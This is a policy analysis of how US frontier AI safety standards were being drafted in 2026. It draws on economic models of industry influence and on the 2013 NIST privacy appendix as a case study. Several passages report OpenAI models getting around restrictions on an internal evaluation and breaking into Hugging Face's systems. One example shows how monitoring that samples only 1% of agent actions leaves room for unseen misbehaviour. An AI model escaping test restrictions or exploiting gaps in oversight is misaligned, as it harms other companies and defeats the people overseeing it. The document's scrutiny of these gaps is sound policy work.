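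Eight months is a long time in frontier AI, but Simcoe measured how long agreement took, not how good the standards were, and in the model a committee that argues for longer may settle on a better proposal. Internet standards are also largely self-enforcing, because a company that ignores a protocol cannot exchange data with other companies' products, whereas a company that skips a safety test saves money. Simcoe suggests that in areas such as codes of conduct, the conflict may show up in compliance, forum shopping or competing standards instead of delay. Developers who expect no one to enforce a safety standard have less reason to hold it up, so quick agreement may be a bad sign.

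### Rules that rivals can't afford

The models above all explain why a standard might be too weak or too late. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a company might want one that is too strict. They describe a market with one dominant company and many small rivals. If the dominant company can raise its rivals' costs, the rivals sell less and the market price rises. The dominant company doesn't have to drive them out or lose money first, as it would in a price war. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

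Such a strategy pays, even if the dominant company sells no more than before, when the price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise equals the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) multiplied by

1 / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *m*) × *r*)),

where *m* is the dominant company's market share, *d* is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which rivals sell more. With a market share of one half, *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 1, the multiplier is one half. A rule that adds $10 per customer to the rivals' costs would raise the price by $5. The dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $5 per customer to its own.

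Safety testing makes this more likely because testing a model costs much the same whether it has a million users or a hundred million. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose a standard requires testing that costs every developer 20 a year, and that a large developer makes a yearly profit of 300 and a small one makes 15. The small developer would lose 5 a year after paying for the tests, so it closes. The large developer's profit falls to 280, but if the small developer's customers switch to it and add 25 to its profit, it finishes with 305, more than it made before the standard. If those customers add only 10, it finishes with 290 and should oppose the standard.

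The small developer's closure may leave society better off if the company could not pay for necessary tests, since a dangerous model does as much harm whether its developer is large or small. The rule is objectionable when a cheaper test would have given the same protection, or when the expensive part is paperwork with little bearing on safety.

### Why developers might want a strict standard for good reasons

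The models that predict weak standards leave out the reputation that developers share. One company's accident could drive customers away from all developers and lead to a rushed law, so even a self-interested developer can gain from preventing a competitor's accident.

Suppose developers together bear 60(1 − *s*) of accident costs through lost business. In the illustration, this raises the stringency they choose from *p* to *p* + 0.3. With a 10% threat of law they now choose 0.4 instead of 0.1, and with a 50% threat they choose 0.8 instead of 0.5, close to the best level of 0.9. Critics who assume that industry will always write a weak standard should take this substantial improvement seriously.

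Concern about a competitor's accident leads to strict precautions only when developers act together. With ten equal developers and no threat of law, developers choosing jointly settle on a precaution level of 0.3. A developer choosing alone settles on 0.03, because it pays the full cost of its own precautions and receives a tenth of the benefit. Each would therefore sincerely support a common standard of 0.3 but be tempted to break it. Concern about a competitor's accident is thus a good reason to write a strict standard but a much weaker reason to follow it, unless someone checks compliance.

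*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with an economic model of AI development. One company builds a general AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and the product's safety depends on what both invest. In some cases, a minimum safety requirement makes both companies better off and the product safer, because each can count on the other to do its share. Companies in that position would want regulation and might ask for it. But a weak requirement on the company that adapts the model can lead the general developer to invest less, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

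### How to tell the motives apart

Developers' fear of a law leads to a standard that is too weak, while their wish to burden rivals leads to one that shuts those rivals out. Both motives can shape the same document. For example, a large developer might press for vague thresholds, because precise ones would constrain its best models, and accept heavy documentation requirements, because it can easily afford them. The overall strictness of a standard is therefore a poor guide to why developers supported it. It is more useful to ask who would find each requirement expensive.

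Whether a developer wants the standard to become compulsory is also evidence of its motives. A company that hopes to forestall a law wants the standard to stay voluntary, while one that hopes to burden its rivals needs them to comply. The second company will therefore favour a law, or at least customers and insurers who insist on the standard. But a company worried about a competitor's accident will also want everyone to comply, so this preference alone doesn't distinguish concern about safety from a wish to burden rivals.

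A proposal that makes safety cheaper for small companies would help distinguish these last two motives. The table shows what a developer acting consistently on each motive would do.

| What happens | Forestalling a law | Burdening rivals | Preventing a rival's accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes making the standard compulsory | Opposes it | Supports it | Supports it |
| Someone proposes a shared laboratory where small developers can test cheaply | Has little reason to object | Opposes it | Supports it |
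| A bill that would have regulated developers fails | Wants a looser text | Does not change its position | Does not change its position |

Real companies have mixed motives, and their lawyers, engineers and lobbyists may disagree. A developer may oppose a shared laboratory because it fears leaks, without considering its competitors' costs. The failed bill is a cleaner test in some ways, because it changes the threat of legislation without changing the technology. If developers asked for looser wording in the months after the bill failed, and no new evidence about the risks had appeared, the most likely explanation would be that they had accepted the stricter wording to forestall a law. An outsider would need dated drafts and a record of who asked for each change to check this.

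## The drafting record of frontier AI safety standards

A reader can trace some phrases in the Cybersecurity Framework to the workshop where someone asked for them. This is possible for few of the frontier AI texts that the US government and developers worked on in 2026, because the drafts are secret or not yet published. Of five notable American efforts, only one follows the rules for a voluntary consensus standard.

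### What drafters had in 2013 and what they have now

When NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework, committees had already written most of the material, and companies had used it for years. Even the simple outcome about listing devices cited six existing documents. A similar outcome for frontier AI might be that the developer knows whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A drafter looking for references for that outcome would find mainly test methods that are still changing and the developers' own safety policies.

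METR's inventory of those policies is the best guide to what a drafter could copy. It covers twelve developers, including Meta, Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere, and most of the policies share the elements below. The last column lists questions that the drafters of a common standard would have to settle for all developers.

| Element | What the policies generally provide | What a standard would have to settle |
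|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Descriptions of abilities that would make severe harm possible | Which test result counts as crossing the threshold |
| Security of model weights | Stronger protection for more capable models | Which attackers the protection must withstand |
| Safeguards on use | Measures to stop customers misusing a released model | How often the safeguards may fail |
| Conditions for halting | A pause in development or release if safeguards are not ready | Who decides, and who can overrule them |
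| Thorough testing | Attempts to draw out everything the model can do | How much effort is enough |
| Timing of tests | Tests before release, and often at intervals in training | How long the intervals may be |
| Accountability | Internal oversight, sometimes with outside review | What outsiders get to see |
| Updating | Periodic review of the policy | Whether a developer may loosen a threshold it is about to cross |

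Developers agree much more on the second column than on how to answer the questions in the third. The Frontier Model Forum cites the twelve policies as a sign of "growing industry consensus" and acknowledges that best practice is still evolving in places. A committee could truthfully say it had codified this consensus and still leave every hard question to each developer, much as the CSF leaves each organisation to write its own Target Profile.

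Existing practice also goes out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, partly because risks now appear during development. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. A standard that required tests only before release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during a test.

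The break-in also shows that one company's AI test can harm another company. In 2013, thousands of water companies, banks and hospitals stood to lose money and customers from their own breaches. Those breaches hurt other people too, as drivers found when Colonial Pipeline shut down, but an operator that argued for weak guidance was also arguing for weak advice to itself. In the break-in, Hugging Face had to deal with the results of OpenAI's test. OpenAI may bear some of the cost, since it faces a class action over the incident, but a lawsuit would be little help after a serious biological attack.

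Theft of a model's weights is an exception, because the developer loses its most valuable property. Drafters can also base this part of a standard on established texts such as ISO/IEC 27001. Frontier AI therefore most resembles the cybersecurity of 2013 in matters of ordinary security, and a weak chapter on that subject would be hard to excuse. For dangerous-capability thresholds, drafters have much less established work to draw on, and developers have less self-interest in making the thresholds strict.

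There are also only about a dozen frontier developers, so silence from the leading three would leave a very large gap. NIST could hear from hundreds of organisations that had run security programmes, and did not depend heavily on any one of them.

Researchers proposed borrowing from cybersecurity before most of the current efforts began. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends starting with a "functional" approach like that of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). An organisation identifies the essential categories of safety and security work, such as governance or protection against insiders, and then maps them to outcomes it should achieve. IAPS considered this approach the most ready for use because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already supplied categories. Two other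 approaches, which sort the work by the stages of a model's life or by attackers' techniques, would have needed more development.

The argument for broad categories is that they help against risks nobody has foreseen. For example, a developer that limits who can copy its weights is safer from both foreign spies and angry employees. But categories and outcomes only identify the areas a developer should address, and the developer still decides how much is enough. The CSF had the same weakness. IAPS suggested that either NIST or the Frontier Model Forum could establish consensus on the scheme at the highest level. The choice between them probably matters little for a list of headings, but it would matter a great deal for thresholds, because if the Forum set them, its members would be setting their own.

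### NIST's framework, zero drafts and tests

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. As with cybersecurity, it consulted widely but made the final decisions on the text. The framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a bank that scores loan applications to a frontier developer. It has no capability thresholds or rule about when to stop. During the drafting, NIST indicated that someone would still have to turn the high-level principles into practical guidance for catastrophic risks. NIST's later draft on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, provides more of this guidance.

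NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts". It gathers suggestions from interested parties, writes a first draft and submits it to private standards bodies, which decide what to keep. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group that will write such drafts on how to test and evaluate AI systems, and another that will design templates for documenting models and data. A good first draft can save a committee months, and its writers will probably have a lot of influence on the final version.

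It is hard to find out who those writers are listening to. The groups belong to a NIST consortium of about 280 organisations, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In 2013, by contrast, NIST posted every response and webcast its workshops. The consortium accepts qualified new members first come, first served, which does nothing to balance the interests represented, and companies that pay someone to watch for federal notices will tend to apply first.

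FedScoop also treats the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name as part of a shift in priorities under President Trump. The work has changed less than the new name might suggest, since one of the six task groups covers chemical and biological security and NIST still tests frontier models.

NIST does this testing through CAISI, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October, AISI called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its new name after the President ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let government evaluators test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often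 supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the model itself can do.

These agreements may help standards indirectly, although they aren't standards themselves and a developer cannot formally fail them. An agency that has run 40 evaluations can judge whether a proposed test really takes six months, so a committee need not rely on a developer's word. The agreements' weakness is that they depend on the government in office. NIST renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House, and a later administration could do the same.

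### A consensus standard at INCITS

On 16 June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people to help write a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (ANSI, 2026) gives the project number, INCITS 594202x, and the host, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). ANSI accredits INCITS, so ANSI's rules on balance, appeals and written answers to objections apply. Of the five efforts, this is the only one in which an environmental campaigner or a university researcher could join, object to a sentence and insist on a reply.

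The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and risks such as new cyber or biological threats, at every stage of risk management. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so any judgement of how strict it is would be guesswork. Its title describes a framework, which may mean a list of processes with no minimum standard to meet, but committees sometimes write firm requirements under titles that sound less demanding.

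The Frontier Model Forum is prominent in the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, says in ANSI's announcement that the standard will keep risk management up to date with the technology. He was due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum's prominence is reasonable because its members have the experience the committee needs, but it also means that the companies the standard would cover are well organised from the first day. ANSI's rules limit producers' share of the votes, but smaller groups would still have to spare an engineer for a long series of meetings.

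The internet standards that Simcoe studied took an average of 774 days. At that pace, counting from the June invitation, INCITS would finish its work at the end of July 2028. Frontier developers will probably have released several generations of models by then. AISI sees formal standards as a later step for much the same reason. It wants to work with developers first on technical best practice, which could then inform a standard. It does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

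### The White House's unpublished framework

The government's release framework moved much faster, and almost entirely out of public view. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies the executive order behind it as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, and notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the next day, 2 June. The order asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier draft had provided for a much longer review period. The final version followed months of infighting within the administration.

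By July the White House was negotiating with companies over benchmarks and timelines for advanced models, and over who should get access to them in the United States and abroad. It finished the framework in August but, CBS News found, had not released it a month later. Axios reported that three developers had reviewed and edited the text.

Asking companies to comment was normal. NIST changed its cybersecurity drafts at companies' request throughout 2013, and some of the changes were improvements. Anyone can compare those drafts and judge whether NIST conceded too much. But only the three developers and the White House would know if the developers had asked for an easier threshold, or for a test that smaller competitors could not afford.

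The White House could argue that developers would train their models to do badly on published questions and so appear less dangerous. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a weaker reason to hide the rule for what happens after a bad result. The three developers have already read the framework, so secrecy mainly affects their competitors and the public.

"Voluntary" may not describe the arrangement well either. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI had a reason to stress the faults of existing practice, because it was promoting its own plan to make developers' safety policies meet federal minimum standards. But it isn't alone in the complaint. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how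 the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had shown a month earlier that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight.

The framework may since have added the missing criteria. If so, a developer could now fail to meet them and have its release delayed, a more serious consequence than any company faces under the CSF. An outsider would not be able to tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

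### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which have also published frontier safety policies, did not sign. The accord is public, but there is no public record of earlier drafts, so it is unclear whether the White House or the companies wrote the main provisions.

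The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company should have four layers of control:

1. "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models hacking other systems;
2. an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
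3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

It would be easy to show that a company had failed to appoint an auditor, but much harder to show that its controls were not robust. The audit is also limited because it checks whether controls operate as the company intends, and the company decides what it intends. For example, a developer's monitoring software might be meant to read only 1% of what its agents do during tests. An auditor who confirmed this would report that the control operates as intended. The developer would pass its audit even though an agent that broke into another company's server would probably do so in the 99% that the software doesn't read.

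The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to when they met the President's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee should have met to review compliance. The companies only "will aim" to meet the deadline for the committee meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

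These dates make it easier to tell whether the companies have kept the accord. On New Year's Day a journalist can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, and a refusal to answer would be informative. However, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. It is also unclear whether all six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each will write its own. The controls are to cover "critical areas", but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, notes that nobody has fully defined these areas.

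President Trump called the accord morally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* finds no announced means of enforcing it and quotes Trump's reason for relying on the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If this is true, it is as much an argument against the third layer as against government inspectors, since an external auditor would have the same difficulty. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that outsiders can learn a good deal when a developer gives them access.

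Most critics rejected the whole approach. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had told reporters of the accord, "this is a start". A federal law is unlikely to follow soon, because the President opposes one and Congress is deadlocked.

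A public promise may be more legally binding than those who made it intended. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step with gaps and argues that the FTC may be able to enforce such promises. Federal law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, so if a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive without a new AI law.

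The argument works best for promises that are easy to check. A lawyer could prove that a company hired nobody, but experts would argue at length over whether its controls were "robust". Companies that take the legal risk seriously therefore have a reason to avoid precise wording in the next version. Deception also depends on what the company claimed, so a developer that accurately described weak controls might not be liable.

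Whether the FTC would bring such a case is uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a source told reporters the day after the signing that the agency had opened a broad investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had harmed consumers. The investigation will examine unfair and deceptive practices. It isn't an attempt to enforce the accord, because it began before the Hugging Face incident became public. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies should be liable for harm their AI products cause. He is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates, which might make him more attentive to broken promises or more reluctant to discredit one of the President's projects.

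### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' most ambitious plan is a permanent standards organisation, which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US brokers under government oversight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models.

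OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. About a week later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of the plan is 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The plan differs from the July proposal in several ways.

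| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The three companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Washington backs the body | None |
| Testing | The body reviews models up to 30 days before release | The body supports testing by third parties; whether it also runs tests is undecided |
| Control | A board with a majority of independent experts, plus industry, government and open-source members | Candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser under discussion |
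| Coverage | Every frontier model, including foreign and open ones; start-ups and universities exempt | Membership unsettled; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
| Compulsion | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US market | No enforcement powers set out |

Under the September plan, the authority would also write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certification is urgent because six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December and there is no recognised list of qualified ones. Each company will have to choose its own auditor, and could reasonably prefer one it expects to work well with.

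The authority does not appear to have launched. The companies hoped to start it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December. There is also no sign of a draft standard. As of September, the working group had not yet contacted some of the people it considered for senior posts. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, which suggests how few experts are independent of both the developers and the government.

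Accounts of why the government dropped out differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Both accounts could be right, because officials who already disliked the order could have cited these objections to argue against it.

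A failed bill would help to reveal developers' motives, and this is close to one. The September plan is looser than the July proposal, which would make sense if the companies had mainly wanted to head off a law. But this is weak evidence that they were only pretending, because the White House asked for the change and the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. The requirements in the authority's first draft will be better evidence, particularly if Congress is still at an impasse when the draft appears.

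Huang objected mainly to the warnings behind the scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he called them irresponsible and said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. The Hugging Face break-in shows that some of the harms a standard would address have already happened, though it doesn't prove the most extreme warnings. Two weeks after those remarks, Huang signed the Joint Commitment, as did Zuckerberg. Both apparently found controls run by their own companies easier to accept than a separate body to enforce them.

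Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected from the opposite direction. He accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that everybody agreed AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with those developers, but others in the industry share his worry. They told The Information that the authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards.

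The commercial motive is plausible. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper models that customers can run themselves. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best of these were only about four months behind. Von Thun adds that many of the leading developers' safety concerns are sincere. A company with such concerns can still benefit from a rule that a cheaper competitor cannot meet.

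The July proposal partly answers the cartel charge. It exempted start-ups, gave open-source developers a place alongside the independent experts, and had industry pay most of the cost of testing. A company that wanted mainly to burden its rivals would have little reason to finance their tests. The September plan has not settled any of these points. The companies also have a legal reason to include competitors, since three large companies writing rules alone would have trouble claiming the antitrust protection given to standards bodies.

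The other common criticism is that the new body may change very little. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already work together on safety practices through the Forum. The new authority would add something if it could publish an auditor's bad report or withdraw a certificate, but nobody has yet announced that it could do either.

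### The four questions applied to the American efforts

The table applies the four questions about credibility to each effort as it stood in early December 2026.

| Effort | Could a developer fail? | Can an outsider find out? | Does failure cost anything? | Could the text keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and CAISI's tests | Hardly; the framework has no pass mark and the tests have no formal one | Only from what CAISI or the developer publishes | Little, unless a law or contract refers to the framework | The tests can change with each model; the framework changes slowly |
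| INCITS project | Unknown until there is a draft | The text should be public; nobody has arranged checks | Only through a law, contract or court | Probably not without continuous maintenance |
| White House framework | Possibly | No | Perhaps a delayed release | Yes, but nobody outside would see the changes |
| Joint Commitment | Yes on dates and appointments, hardly on the quality of controls | Partly; auditors report to the company's board | Reputation, and perhaps an FTC case | The companies have agreed to meet regularly |
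| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | There is no text yet | Depends on its rules for incidents and audits | No powers announced | Probably faster than a formal committee |

No effort does well on all four criteria. The INCITS project has the fairest procedure but has not published any text. The White House framework may have real consequences, but outsiders cannot read it. The Joint Commitment comes closest to giving the public something to check, though this is mostly whether certain jobs are filled.

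Other governments have mainly issued appeals. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, and another call came from Paris in November. The EU is further along and has a Code of Practice and a standards committee that work alongside a binding law.

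In the United States, penalties are more likely to come from the states than from any of the five efforts. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Tam also advises businesses that buy AI to check their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting duties. Such duties in contracts could give a standard some force without legislation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If the INCITS project takes until July of that year, the first auditors there may start work before they have an agreed standard.

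## Draft comparisons and membership counts as evidence of developers' influence

Economic models predict that developers will sometimes press for weak rules and sometimes for rules their rivals can't afford to follow. To find out whether they did either in a particular case, a researcher can compare successive drafts with the comments filed between them, or count how many committee members represented developers. Comparing drafts takes much longer but is usually more informative.

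### How to compare drafts

The researcher compares two drafts, marks every substantive change and looks for a comment that requested it. Drafters will have granted some requests fully or partly and refused others. Some changes will match no request.

Rejected requests for changes matter as much as accepted ones. Among hundreds of comments, at least one nearly always resembles a given change, so a researcher who ignores the rejected requests will attribute nearly every change to influence. Changes that nobody requested give some idea of how much the drafters revised on their own initiative.

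Even a complete tally of requested changes can support different conclusions about who had more influence. Suppose companies file 300 requests and the drafters grant 90, while public interest groups file 20 and the drafters grant 8. The groups have the higher success rate, 40% against 30%, but companies account for 92% of the granted changes. A tally also counts a corrected cross-reference the same as a deleted test.

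The method's main weakness is that a change that follows a request may have had another cause. The drafters may have already planned it, or a minister may have privately asked for it. The inference is stronger if the new text repeats the request's unusual wording, if the drafters cited the request as their reason, or if somebody else had asked for the opposite. The method also requires public drafts, so it can't be applied to the White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models.

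### The privacy appendix in the Cybersecurity Framework

Cybersecurity can intrude on privacy. A company looking for intruders may read its employees' messages, log the websites they visit and pass customers' details to the government. The 2013 executive order therefore required NIST to include methods of protecting privacy and civil liberties in the CSF, and NIST put them in an appendix.

NIST's *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*, published in October 2013, devotes eight pages to this Appendix B, which goes through the core category by category. NIST based the appendix on the Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs), long-established rules under which an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs, tell people what it does with their data and let them correct mistakes. On access control, for example, NIST told organisations to limit their use of personal data "to the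 minimum amount necessary".

Privacy advocates had already won some changes by then. JD Supra reports that NIST added detail after earlier commenters urged it to do more with the FIPPs. A hostile commentator on Mondaq compared the October text with the August draft and attributed another addition, on protecting the content of communications, to privacy groups. He also credited NIST with answering one of his objections by narrowing a passage on company policies to data involved in cybersecurity.

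NIST had also deleted "should" throughout the appendix to make it more flexible. The Mondaq commentator thought this arguably made the text harsher, because it turned recommendations to companies into commands. A researcher who measured strictness by counting "should" would have recorded a large concession to industry.

Four letters from December 2013, all headed "Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments", show how far apart the commenters were.

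According to Pearson (2013), a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, representatives of the car, communications, finance, government contracting and information technology industries reached a consensus in discussions that NIST's privacy method should be "narrowed and focused" to reflect what companies had already agreed to do. She argued that open-ended duties would discourage organisations from using the framework at all, and she included a complete alternative in a table of nine measures.

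Cate (2013), a law professor writing as an adviser to a policy centre at another law firm, wanted NIST to drop the appendix and move privacy into the framework's core. He feared that the appendix's requirements "may not be voluntary for long". He also pointed out that regulators treat notice and consent as the most basic of the FIPPs, and doubted that they were a sensible basis for security. The objection is fair, because a company cannot realistically ask for an intruder's consent before recording what the intruder does.

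The American Civil Liberties Union and 14 other groups (2013) had read Pearson's letter and asked for the opposite, urging NIST not to "water down the role of FIPPs". They accepted some flexibility, including a statement that the appendix's references were only guidance, but objected to measures that set up a process without specifying what it should achieve.

The Direct Marketing Association and four other trade associations (2013) wanted even less than Pearson did. Their alternative has much the same structure as hers, but it refers to how an organisation collects, uses and stores data instead of "privacy implications".

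On 15 January 2014 NIST announced that Appendix B "did not generate sufficient support through the comments". It said many commenters worried that the method did not reflect consensus practice in the private sector and might therefore limit use of the framework. NIST intended to use the alternative, which participants had discussed at the Raleigh workshop in November, and to add some context on privacy from the comments and other public input.

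The table compares the October draft and Pearson's alternative with the final text of February 2014. The 2014 wording comes from a copy of NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) that marks the later edits.

| Subject | October 2013 draft | Pearson's alternative | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit use and disclosure of personal data to the minimum necessary | "Steps are taken to identify and address the privacy implications" | The same phrase |
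| Monitoring | Use "minimally intrusive methods" and be open about them | Have a process for reviewing the privacy effects | Almost the same |
| Investigating an attack | Keep only the personal data and messages the investigation needs | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Complying with the law | Identify the legal requirements, including constitutional ones | Have a process to support compliance with privacy laws | The same, with regulations and constitutional requirements added |

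All nine of Pearson's measures are in the final text, most with only small changes. NIST added a tenth, a privacy review of the steps an organisation takes to contain an attack. Appendix B had covered this review in another form.

Version 1.0 keeps the FIPPs in a weaker form. It lists most of them, without using the name, as principles organisations "may consider" and "might incorporate" where appropriate. The civil liberties groups had asked for them to be a baseline.

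The change would matter, for example, at an electricity company that keeps ten years of records of every website its employees visit. Under the October draft, an employee could have asked why an investigation of intruders needed records from nine years ago. Under Version 1.0, the company could hold a privacy review, decide to keep everything and still have carried out all ten measures.

Hogan Lovells' *White House Launches Cybersecurity Framework for Corporate Use* (2014) reports that NIST "largely adopted" the firm's alternative. The wording supports this claim, though a law firm has an obvious reason to advertise such a success. The firm also notes that NIST removed its definition of personal information and a subcategory on protecting it. Pearson's letter had argued that a single security programme should protect several types of information, including personal information.

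Industry did not get everything it asked for. NIST kept the word "privacy" where the marketing and retail associations had avoided it. It also left the new method outside the core, although many commenters, including Cate, wanted privacy integrated into it.

This is about as strong as evidence from drafts gets. The wording is distinctive, NIST gave the objections as its reason, and 15 organisations had asked for something else. But the executive order required NIST to use industry practice as far as possible, and NIST had admitted in October that there were few identifiable standards for limiting the effects of cybersecurity on privacy. An appendix that went beyond existing practice was therefore vulnerable no matter who objected to it.

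The weaker text may also have been better in some respects. In *Why Privacy Pros Should Embrace NIST's Final Cybersecurity Framework*, Santalesa, a privacy lawyer who had joined NIST's working calls, welcomed the change because principles designed for other purposes might not fit every industry. The comparison shows that the text required less and that industry supplied the replacement, but not whether NIST was right to accept it.

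### NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models

NIST AI 800-1 is guidance for developers on preventing people from using their models to build weapons, attack computer systems or produce abusive images. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum commented in between.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) has seven objectives, including anticipating misuse, preventing theft of the model and managing the risk before release. Each objective has practices, such as listing the kinds of attacker who might use the model, and suggestions for documents that would show what the developer did. The developer sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and may weigh the model's benefits against the risk.

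The Forum's clearest request concerned "marginal risk", the extra danger a model creates compared with what an attacker could already do. The July draft already told developers to compare a model's help with other resources, such as existing models and digital tools. Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked whether NIST regarded this as a marginal risk approach, because the draft did not use the term. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term and states that the whole document applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

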